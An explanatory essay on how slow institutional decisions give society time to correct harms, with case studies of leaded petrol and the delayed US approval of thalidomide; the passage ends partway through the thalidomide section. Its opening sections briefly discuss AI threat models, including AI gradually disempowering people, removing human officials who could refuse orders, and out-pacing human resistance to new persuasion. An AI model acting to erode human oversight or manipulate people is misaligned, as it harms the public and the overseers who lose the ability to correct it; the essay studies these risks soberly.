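# Institutional decision speed and the time it gives society to correct harms

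## Why institutions decide slowly and what that slowness may protect

Institutional decision speed is how fast a company, ministry, court or legislature gets from raising a question to acting on the answer. In a large organisation, this decision time is usually months or years, because committees meet once a month, lawyers want to see the draft, and somebody has to carry out the decision. The delay is mostly a drawback, but some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that it has also protected society. They argue that when companies and states do harm slowly, other people have time to notice and stop them, and that AI systems that decide and act at machine speed would take that time away.

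But an institution that is slow to approve a harmful project will also be slow to end it. Whether slowness protects anyone therefore depends on when the delay occurs and how much harm builds up in the meantime.

### Where decision time comes from

Top managers and administrators usually take about twelve months to make a strategic decision, according to *How Long Does It Take To Make a Decision*, which draws on interviews about 150 such decisions in public and private organisations. The decisions took between one month and four years, and interruptions lengthened most of them. These figures are approximate because it is nearly impossible to say when a decision begins and ends.

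A US federal agency that wants to regulate something has to gather evidence, estimate costs and benefits, publish a proposal, read public comments and publish a final version. Most agencies must also clear significant drafts with a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules through this process in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. Officials said the most effort went into meeting the requirements of two old statutes, which make agencies get approval before they demand new paperwork from the public and study the effect of rules on small businesses. The White House office reviewed 12 of the 16 rules, and 10 of those changed as a result. The agencies had little data on how much time or staff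 each step used, so nobody could say which steps were worth the time and staff they used.

How long rulemaking takes depends on when you start counting. The consumer group Public Citizen counted from a rule's first appearance on an agency's agenda and found that rules with large economic effects took about 2.5 years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites this figure, along with almost four years for the Environmental Protection Agency. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* counts from the first formal notice and finds a median of 401 days, with 46 per cent of rulemakings taking less than a year and the very long ones concentrated in a few agencies. The two results are compatible because a good part of the delay comes before the first formal notice.

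Consultation seems to add a lot of time. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules that began with an extra early round of public comment took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without it. But Legal Planet notes that agencies may add the extra round because a rule is already complicated or contentious, in which case those difficulties would explain more of the delay than the round itself.

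Vetoes, money and labour account for much of the remaining delay. Any person or office whose agreement is needed can stall a decision by not answering. Most governments vote on their budgets once a year, so even a programme that everybody supports may have to wait for the next vote. People then have to carry out the decision by hiring and training staff, writing software and inspecting sites. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how AI could gradually erode human influence, puts particular weight on this last stage. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers and police can question or refuse an order.

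### Delay by design and delay by accident

Legislators created some of this delay on purpose. US law generally requires a waiting period of at least 30 days between a rule's publication and the date it takes effect, or 60 days for a "major" rule, roughly one with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. Congress can review and reject a rule during the process. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) lists the stated purposes of the comment stage before publication as better rules, fair treatment of the people affected, and political accountability.

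Other delay is unintended. A civil servant's backlog, for example, might still act as a safeguard if a journalist or a court takes up an issue before the civil servant gets to the file.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of delay are removed in different ways. An agency that wants to skip the comment stage must find "good cause" and publish its reasons. GAO found that agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without prior notice between January 2013 and January 2025, and that 55 of the 128 were responses to COVID-19. Those pandemic rules were less likely than others to include estimates of economic effects. But agencies asked for comments after publication on 99 per cent of the interim final rules, the main type of expedited rule in the review, so much of the checking moved to after publication. No such procedure applies to by-product delay, so a department can buy software to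 clear its backlog without anyone having to ask whether the delay did some good.

However, when an official refuses an order, people are protected by the presence of a human in the chain of command, and the hours that person takes are incidental. The official could refuse just as well after a quick decision, but a machine in the same position would not refuse, even if it were slow. Much of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is about this kind of human participation. Its claims about speed are a smaller part and can be separated from the rest.

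### How much harm builds up before correction

The correction lag is the time from the first harm to an effective stop. It has four parts: noticing the harm, tracing its cause, deciding what to do, and carrying that out. If the harm arrives at a steady rate, the total before correction is simply

harm before correction = harm per week × correction lag in weeks.

If a practice harms 100 people a week and the authorities stop it after three years, or 156 weeks, it harms 15,600 people. An automated version running at 50 times the rate would harm 5,000 people a week, or 780,000 over the same three years. To hold the total at 15,600, the authorities would have to stop it in about three weeks (15,600 ÷ 5,000 = 3.12). Few of the rulemaking processes described in the previous pages are nearly that fast, though emergency powers sometimes are.

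The correction window is the time before a harm becomes irreversible or larger than society will accept. Correction works if the lag is shorter than the window. If society will tolerate at most 15,600, the window is three years in the slow case and three weeks in the fast case. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, gives a very similar condition for meaningful human control, which is that overseers must have time to act while they can still change the outcome.

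The formula leaves out a good deal, including the fact that harm rarely arrives at a steady rate. If the practice harms 100 people a week in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third, the total is 36,400, and more than half of it falls in the last year. When a harm is growing, the final months of delay add the most to the total.

More importantly for the argument about AI, the lag may shrink when the rate goes up, because noticing a harm often depends on how many cases there are. Suppose noticing took one of the three years, and nobody saw a pattern until there were 5,200 cases. At 5,000 a week, that many cases accumulate in about a week. But noticing sooner doesn't shorten the tracing, deciding and acting that follow. If those steps still take two years, the total is about 525,000 cases, which is well below 780,000 but still more than thirty times the original figure.

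The largest omission is irreversible harm, which cannot be undone by stopping the cause, paying compensation or restoring an earlier version. An agency that overcharges 15,600 people can refund them, even if late, but it cannot reverse 15,600 deaths. Some harms also have a threshold beyond which a fish stock collapses or a pathogen escapes, and for these the amount of harm per week is a poor guide to how much time is left.

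### When waiting is worth its cost

If correction is slow, an alternative is to wait before acting at all. Waiting pays when

chance that waiting reveals a serious flaw × harm avoided > benefit lost by waiting.

Suppose a six-month wait has a 4 per cent chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise injure 20,000 people. On average, the wait would prevent 800 injuries, so it is worthwhile if it deprives fewer than 800 people of a benefit as large as the harm from one injury.

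The first term is the chance that waiting reveals the flaw, which can be much lower than the chance that there is one. A defect that shows up only after ten years of use will not show up during six months on a shelf. The second term depends on the correction lag. If a company can withdraw a product the moment something goes wrong, waiting avoids very little harm, but if withdrawal takes three years, waiting avoids three years' worth. Slow correction therefore strengthens the case for slow launches. Speed alone does not necessarily strengthen it, because a system that does harm 50 times faster may also deliver its benefits 50 times faster, and then both sides of the inequality grow together. The case for waiting is stronger when harms grow more than benefits do, or when the harms are irreversible.

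*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this formally. In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody is sure which. A firm chooses how far to scale it up at each date and can never scale it back down. People learn by doing, since larger deployment generates evidence, and by waiting, since some effects take time to appear at any scale. Learning by doing risks locking in a dangerous technology, while learning by waiting postpones the gains from a good one. The firm also favours speed because it bears less of the harm than society does or gets more of the benefit.

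If the regulator wants the strongest guarantee against the worst case, the best policy in this setting is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the technology may grow in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Firms may still go slower than the cap, and one that does so despite its bias probably knows something discouraging, so society gains from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower scaling also gives society time to reduce the harm itself, through new laws, safety research or vaccines. The result depends on scaling being irreversible and on the regulator being able to enforce the cap. Ordinary institutional slowness differs from this policy because it holds back good and bad projects alike and does not loosen when the news is good.

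In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem behind all this, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This happens through entrenchment, as industries, jobs and habits grow up around the technology and resist change. Collingridge advised society to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply, and to be wary of those with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure. In the terms above, he wanted society to choose technologies with a short correction lag, and worried less about predicting which of them would go wrong.

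The dilemma is real, but it does not always prevent control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, compares it with about forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks. Regulators did well where they already understood how a technology caused harm, as with new engines that emit familiar pollutants. They also did well in aviation and civilian nuclear power, where engineers built precaution into the equipment and routines. Control usually lagged and then caught up. Millions of dirty cars, for example, were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. The article counts this pattern as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse in the meantime. Regulators did worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define.

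General-purpose AI looks like a case of that last kind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's. If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

### The claim about AI, and two objections

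In their discussion of culture, Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies develop "antibodies" to harmful ideas and technologies through experience. People learned to distrust spam, and slowly and painfully became aware of online radicalisation and the pull of social media. AI could generate and test new forms of persuasion far faster than people can learn to resist them. On this view, the slow spread of ideas between people has so far limited the damage that bad ones could do, and AI would remove that limit.

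MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a broader version of the point with a thought experiment in which all the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happen in the ten years after 1925. In this version, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first bomb test. The Second World War lasts around seven months, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and people walk on the moon in 1929.

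If everything sped up tenfold, human thought included, history would take the same course on a shorter calendar. The trouble is that the acceleration would be uneven. Research might go ten times faster, but people do not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, and elections and terms of office keep to their schedules. So MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which technology over the century advances exactly as it did but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They do not say that the fast century would be worse overall. They say that people would make more of its big decisions badly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) has the same worry about AI that speeds up AI research: understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years, and that part may not get any quicker. (Other forecasters expect slow institutions to hold AI back instead.)

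Under the formula for harm before correction, if harm and correction both run 50 times faster, the total harm is unchanged. The claim is therefore true only if harm speeds up more than correction does.

One objection is that institutions have done enormous harm quickly, without AI and despite extensive paperwork. Kulveit and colleagues concede that societies can change radically within a few years, and have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They answer that these systems still depended on people, who kept some influence over them, and that the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. This is a fair defense of human participation, but it does little to show that slowness protects people, because the correction came very late, after the killing was over. Governments can drop their delays when they think a matter is urgent, as the US record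 of expedited rules suggests on a much milder scale, so delay may offer the least protection when a government is most determined.

The other objection is that societies have often had a long time to correct harms and wasted it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention the tobacco industry, which campaigned for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. A slow harm gives its victims time to organise, but it also gives its producers time to entrench themselves by hiring lobbyists, funding friendly research and becoming major employers.

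Much of the disagreement depends on what triggers correction. If societies respond mainly to the number of victims, they will respond sooner to a faster harm, and losing slowness does less damage than the simple formula implies. If they respond through studies, court cases and elections, which take about as long however fast the harm spreads, the total harm grows almost in proportion to its speed. The claim that slowness protects society is supported by cases in which someone used a delay to find and stop a harm that a quicker decision would have let through. It is weakened by cases in which the evidence was already available and the delay only let the harm continue.

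## Leaded petrol: a harm that took most of a century to stop

Leaded petrol is petrol with a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a compound that stops fuel from igniting too early in the cylinder. This early ignition, called knock, kept engineers from building engines that get more power from their fuel by compressing it harder. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead prevented knock. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in July 2021.

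Society had more time to correct the harm from leaded petrol than it has had for most harms. Lead built up in street dust, soil and bones over decades, and several scientists predicted this before most drivers had bought the fuel.

### Early warnings and a seven-month study

In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would settle on busy streets. Its head, the Surgeon General, asked the chairman of General Motors whether anyone had considered the danger. Midgley replied for the company that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, recounts this exchange and much of what followed.

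Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues that General Motors chose lead over other workable cures for knock. Midgley had driven a car from Dayton to Indianapolis in 1921 on petrol with 30 per cent alcohol, though he thought alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. By 1925, with money invested in lead, he and his superior were telling the press that there was no known alternative.

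In late October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within about ten days, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at two other sites. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to make the lead additive, suspended sales on 5 May 1925. The Surgeon General held a conference on 20 May.

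The meeting lasted less than seven hours. Industry speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers and said that nobody had shown any danger to the public. Several public health scientists answered that the companies should have to show the product was safe. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost every driver would be buying leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation".

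The Surgeon General's committee (1926) had until January to report on the hazard. It examined 252 men, and 134 of them drove cars that ran on leaded petrol or handled the fuel in garages and filling stations. The others were comparison groups, including 61 workers from two plants with a known lead hazard. The examining doctors did not know which group each man was in. Drivers who used leaded petrol had about as much lead in their faeces as drivers who did not. Among garage and filling-station workers, 15 per cent of those who handled leaded petrol had clearly raised lead, against 6 per cent of those who did not, though the second group had only 21 men. The doctors found no definite case of lead poisoning from leaded petrol.

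The committee saw "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled it. Its members acknowledged that they had examined few people after about two years of exposure, and that longer use might cause chronic disease. They asked Congress for money to continue the work.

Sales resumed in 1926 after a pause of about a year. Although the pause came at the best time, before leaded petrol was in general use, it did almost nothing to protect the public. The harm took years to appear and fell most heavily on children, so a seven-month study of men was unlikely to find it.

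### How the industry gained forty years

Nobody did the follow-up research. The U.S. Public Health Service recommended a ceiling of about 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, the amount companies were already using. According to the service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959), Ethyl promised to follow its proposed safety rules, but no state then enacted them, and the service had no legal power over the lead content of petrol. American consumption of tetraethyl lead rose from 0.7 million pounds in 1924 to 510 million in 1956.

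In 1958 Ethyl asked about raising the ceiling, and the committee that considered the request accepted the increase with conditions. It did so despite calling it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the studies proposed in 1926 and saying a conclusive answer was impossible without them. It also noted that some authorities thought people were already close to the tolerable limit.

The industry paid for its own research. The toxicologist Robert Kehoe ran a laboratory in Cincinnati that opened with $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. He compared men who worked directly with tetraethyl lead to men in other jobs at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and could not be very harmful. Critics objected that the second group was exposed too. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead in them as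 well, and took this as confirmation.

Some of the industry's research agreements also required its approval before publication. But suppressing results may have mattered less than choosing which questions anyone studied, which a company can do when it pays for nearly all the research on its product. Social media platforms later had the same power through their control of user data.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out the age of the Earth. That work required him to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he began to ask where the lead came from. He concluded from Greenland ice, ocean fish and ancient human remains that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. In a 1965 paper, he argued that the levels Kehoe called normal were only typical. Kehoe reviewed the paper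 and recommended publication so that others could demolish it. According to Needleman and Gee, Patterson then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university asked for his dismissal.

### The American phase-down

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the authority to regulate fuel. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers planned to fit to meet limits on other exhaust gases. General Motors, which had sold Ethyl in 1962, now wanted lead-free petrol for its new cars.

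Older cars could still have burned leaded petrol until they wore out, so the EPA prepared a second rule on health grounds. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe drafting it as young officials whom few colleagues expected to succeed. The agency proposed the rule in February 1972 and issued it in December 1973, after an environmental group won a court order that forced a decision. That was quick for a federal rule. Lead companies sued, and the litigation took longer than the rulemaking. A court set the rule aside in January 1975, and the full court restored it in March 1976.

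The companies also tried to delay regulation in other ways. A lobbyist offered Hanson a better-paid job, and lawyers questioned Bridbord under oath for two days. An industry delegation told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential mineral. During the oil shortage of 1973, a newspaper advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000.

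Some of the resistance was sincere. The federal health department also opposed the rule, partly because some specialists feared it would draw attention away from lead paint. Paint caused the severe poisonings that doctors saw, so their worry was reasonable given the evidence they had.

The rule worked quickly once it took effect. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, according to KFF Health News' *Exposure To Lead In Gas As Kids Dulled IQ* (2022). UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used it in 2002, when UNEP began a campaign against it. Algeria was the last country to stop. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

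### Which part of the correction took longest

The American correction lag divides roughly as follows.

| Part of the lag | From and to | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing harm to the public | First sales in 1923 to Patterson's paper in 1965 | 42 |
| Tracing it to petrol | 1965 to the EPA's first proposal in 1972 | 7 |
| Deciding | 1972 to the court ruling of 1976 | 4 |
| Carrying it out | 1976 to the ban in 1996 | 20 |

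These boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence that low exposure reduces IQ to 1979, when Needleman and colleagues compared lead in children's milk teeth with their test results. If that date is right, the EPA made its decision before anyone had finished tracing the cause. Carrying out the correction worldwide took 45 years, slightly longer than noticing the harm.

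Deciding was the shortest stage, and deciding instantly would have saved only four of the 73 years. But American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year in the early 1970s, so at that rate they released another 800,000 tons between the first proposal and the final ruling.

### The damage

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many IQ points Americans lost to lead. They used blood measurements for 11,616 children aged one to five, taken in national surveys between 1976 and 2016. There were no representative measurements for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead back to 1940 from leaded petrol consumption, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then sorted people into seven bands of childhood blood lead and multiplied the number of people in each band by an IQ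 loss taken from an earlier study that pooled data on children in several countries.

People alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 points per person. Those born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average. Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged american mental health* (2024) reports that the same researchers later used this approach to estimate lead's effect on mental health.

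The figure covers childhood lead exposure from all sources, including paint and pipes, so it does not isolate the effect of petrol. The exposure levels before 1976 are predictions. The figure omits losses among people born before 1940 and anyone who had died by 2015.

Much of the damage came late. Multiplying the average loss by the number of people in each age group gives about 346 million IQ points for those born between 1961 and 1975, or 42 per cent of the total. That share is somewhat inflated because the total excludes older people who died before 2015, but leaded petrol had been on sale for 38 years when the first of this group were born. The losses are also largely permanent, so the harm to any one child could be corrected for only a few years, whatever Congress or the courts did later.

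### Why the ozone layer was quicker

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1987, thirteen years after the hypothesis, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cutting CFC production. With lead, 54 years passed between Clark's warning and a national rule that took effect.

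Substitutes explain part of the difference. Spray-can makers could switch to other propellants, and by the mid-1980s chemical companies expected to be able to make replacements for many other uses. Leaded petrol also had a possible substitute. American government tests in 1933 found that a blend with 20 per cent alcohol performed almost exactly as well, but nobody published the report.

It also helped that a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so negotiators had few firms to win over. But few companies made tetraethyl lead either, so this cannot be the whole explanation. CFC makers could also hope to earn money from the replacements, which probably mattered more. Needleman recalled asking a DuPont man at dinner, after a good deal of wine, why the company had not developed a safer petrol additive. The man said that its economists expected petrol consumption to level off and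 would not put $100 million into research. This is one person's memory, but it fits the company's behaviour.

In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. The public could see the ozone hole on maps, but had no similar picture of the lead in street dust. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, and *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) treats the agreement as action taken under uncertainty.

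Even this correction was slow in absolute terms. Mégie (2006) stresses the delay between a cause and its effects. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades after production stops. Still, the UN estimated that acting from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts (cited in slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, 2013).

### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected histories of this kind, including those of asbestos, CFCs and overfishing. A second volume in 2013 added more, including a chapter on lead by Needleman and Gee. The first volume found many cases in which authorities ignored early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones. Its preface, quoted in the agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack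 of trusted information. Lead fits this only in part. Between 1926 and 1965, trustworthy information was missing because almost nobody outside the industry had money to look for it.

Every case in the first volume is a warning that proved right, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often warnings prove right. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. Many contributors had taken part in the events they described. Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Needleman co-wrote the one on lead after years of industry attacks on his research.

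In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. Four qualified: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The rest included alarms on which no government had acted and measures that reduced one risk but raised another.

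Under this definition, an alarm that nobody can disprove never counts as false, however weak the evidence for it, so four in 88 is not a false-alarm rate. The possible link between mobile phones and brain cancer is one of the unsettled cases, and the agency had issued early warnings about it in 2007, 2009 and 2011. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the criteria in the journal article behind the review could classify even non-existent risks as real. For example, the article treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values.

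The review is good evidence that critics of regulation listed some real hazards as false alarms. It is much weaker evidence that precaution is usually right or that mistaken precautions do little harm. The response to the 1976 swine flu scare caused some deaths.

### Whether slowness protected anyone

Leaded petrol did both fast and slow harm, so the two can be compared directly. The fast harm killed factory workers within days, and newspapers covered the deaths. Sales stopped about six months later, and the companies adopted new safety procedures. By 1959 the Public Health Service, which got some of its information from the companies, knew of no further clinical poisoning from making, blending or using the additive, apart from accidents during tank cleaning. The slow harm came from the same product, under the same officials, and continued for half a century. In this case the fast harm was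 easier to correct because its speed made the victims and the cause obvious.

The slow spread of leaded petrol reduced the total harm, even though society made little use of the time. Fewer children breathed the exhaust in 1930 than in 1970. If leaded petrol had reached its peak within five years, and scientists had taken just as long to notice the harm, the total harm would have been much larger. There is little reason to think scientists would have noticed sooner, because a child who loses a few IQ points has no symptom that points to petrol.

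The industry used the time better than society did. By the mid-1930s leaded petrol had at least 70 per cent of the American market, and in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising its safety. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, lists leaded petrol with tobacco and asbestos in an argument for regulating companies that use AI. The case supports that argument better than it supports keeping institutions slow, because once the EPA existed, it needed less than two years to write the rule.

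Slow growth also gradually removed the means of detecting the harm, because researchers can measure what a little lead does to children only by comparing them with children who have less. By the late 1970s, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, 99.8 per cent of young American children had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre, a level that later prompted medical concern. Bridbord and Hanson point out that researchers could not identify the effects of the lowest exposures until the phase-down had begun and some children had less lead in their blood.

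## Thalidomide: how a delayed approval limited a disaster

Thalidomide is a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal sold from 1957 until November 1961, when doctors linked it to an epidemic of severe birth defects. It damaged the limbs, eyes, ears, hearts or other organs of at least 10,000 children worldwide. Very few of them were American, because the drug never went on sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept finding the application to sell it incomplete until news of the birth defects arrived from Germany.

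The FDA's delay in approving thalidomide is probably the best-known example of a slow decision that prevented harm. The delay protected people even though nobody at the agency had foreseen the birth defects.

### Four years on the West German market

Grünenthal launched thalidomide in November 1957 as Contergan. Germans could buy it without a prescription, and advertisements called it as harmless as a sugar cookie, according to DW's *Thalidomide survivors still struggle 60 years on* (2021). The main evidence for its safety was that enormous doses did not kill mice. But *The History of Thalidomide*, a book chapter on how companies tested the drug, explains that the mice had absorbed very little of it and that nobody had measured how much reached their blood. George Somers, a pharmacologist at the British distributor, Distillers, later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution and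 found it highly toxic. Grünenthal had just begun selling a similar preparation for children.

From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and dizziness. In October a neurologist asked whether the drug might be damaging nerves, and the company answered that it had not heard of any such side effects. When another neurologist wrote a paper on 20 patients, company representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 known cases of nerve damage, and Grünenthal took steps to restrict the drug to prescription.

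The first affected child was born in December 1956, before the drug's launch, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought home samples. In 1959 a Munich gynaecologist described a baby with phocomelia, a condition in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. The condition was so rare that he could find no similar case in the German literature. A clinic in Krefeld saw four children with limb defects in all of the 1950s and then 13 in ten months.

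In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician who had been going door to door to find the cause, visited two more families and found that both mothers had taken Contergan. He sent Grünenthal an express letter on 16 November. A newspaper reported the suspicion on 26 November, and the company withdrew the drug the next day. Almost all of the five-year correction lag was spent noticing the harm and tracing its cause, and only 11 days on deciding and acting.

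About 5,000 of the affected children were West German. DW reports that four or five in every ten children exposed to the drug died shortly after birth. Many more died in the womb, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021).

### Why the cause was hard to find

Thalidomide does its damage between about the 35th and 50th day after a woman's last period, and the birth follows seven or eight months later. By then a mother may well have forgotten taking a sleeping pill. When Lenz asked one family about drugs taken during the pregnancy, they listed ten but not Contergan. Other women took thalidomide unknowingly, in remedies that combined several drugs. Women who took it only after the 50th day could have healthy babies, which made the pattern harder to see. Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still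 doubted the connection in April 1962.

The same gap between exposure and birth limited how much harm withdrawing the drug could prevent. Two of the survivors in DW's report were born in April and May 1962, five and six months after sales stopped. Their injuries were probably already irreversible when Grünenthal withdrew the drug.

West Germany also had no national register of birth defects that could have shown a sudden rise, and each doctor saw only a few cases. The Nazi state had used compulsory registration to find and murder disabled people, and after the war officials were reluctant to collect such records again. The German Medical Association was still calling for a national register in 2022, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Fehlbildungen bei Neugeborenen* (2022).

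Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn describe a consensus in the 1950s that certain hormone drugs could masculinise female fetuses. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada* is therefore too generous when it offers another explanation, that scientists did not yet know drugs could pass from mother to fetus. The idea was available, but West Germany did little research on outside causes of birth defects and had no effective drug law requiring companies to look for them.

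At a criminal trial that began in 1968, prosecutors accused nine people from Grünenthal of lying to doctors about nerve damage and suppressing reports of it. According to the Sydney Morning Herald, the defendants replied that they had acted promptly and that nobody had proved thalidomide caused the deformities. The trial ended in 1970 without a verdict, after a settlement. The two-year delay between the first reports of nerve damage and the move to prescription-only sale probably increased the harm. Austria sold the drug only on prescription, and relatively few affected children were born there.

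William McBride, an obstetrician at a Sydney hospital with 4,000 births a year, traced the cause much faster. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961, he delivered three babies with similar limb defects. He went through the mothers' notes and found that thalidomide was the only drug they had all been given. The hospital stopped using it on 13 June. McBride also told the Australian representatives of Distillers, but the London office did not receive his report until 21 November. Three cases were enough to make him suspicious because the defect was so rare and visible, a clue that doctors did not have with leaded petrol.

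### The sixty-day clock

The American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to sell thalidomide on 12 September 1960. According to Warsh (2018), Kelsey's biographer, the FDA considered the application routine because Merrell had included glowing reports from Europe. Kelsey had joined the agency only in August, and her supervisors gave her the file because they expected no trouble with a sleeping pill.

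Under American law at the time, a new drug was approved by default if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The company had to show that the drug was safe, but not that it worked. In recollections that the FDA published, Kelsey described a reminder that went round on the fifty-ninth day of every application in case somebody was "asleep at the switch", which she understood had happened once.

A dissatisfied reviewer could declare an application incomplete and list its faults. The company then had to send more material, and the 60 days began again. Kelsey sent her first such letter on 10 November 1960, just before the deadline, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. She and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, had found problems. Merrell had supplied about thirty doctors' reports, but many were testimonials rather than studies. The chemist, who read German,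 found mistakes in the translations. The pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, which was also the weakness in Grünenthal's mouse tests. Kelsey also showed the file to her husband, a pharmacologist, who called one part of it "an interesting collection of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

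The FDA therefore had to work promptly to delay thalidomide. Kelsey had to finish a review before each deadline and give specific reasons for withholding approval. If she had let the file sit on her desk, the drug would have gone on sale in November 1960.

On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a doctor in Aberdeenshire. It described four patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time and developed cramps, unsteadiness, and tingling first in the feet and then in the hands. Stopping the drug eased the symptoms but did not remove them. Kelsey did not read the letter until late January or early February because the journal was delayed, as she remembered it, by a mail strike.

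Until then, Kelsey had objected that the evidence was thin, and Merrell could hope to fix that by sending more. Now she knew of a specific injury, nerve damage. Joseph Murray, who dealt with the FDA for Merrell, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it. After travelling to Europe, he suggested that the nerve damage was not very serious and might be due to poor diet. Kelsey was unconvinced, and in May 1961 she wrote to him that the company had not been forthright.

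The nerve damage also made Kelsey ask about pregnancy. If a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult, a fetus might be at risk from up to nine months of it. Several other drugs had recently harmed newborns, and she had once studied the effect of quinine on embryos. Merrell had no data except from a study of women in late pregnancy, and it was unwilling to do another. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes a memo of 26 September 1961 in which she recorded telling Murray she was concerned about a possible effect on the fetus. Murray was trying to get the drug on sale in time for Christmas, when sedatives sold best.

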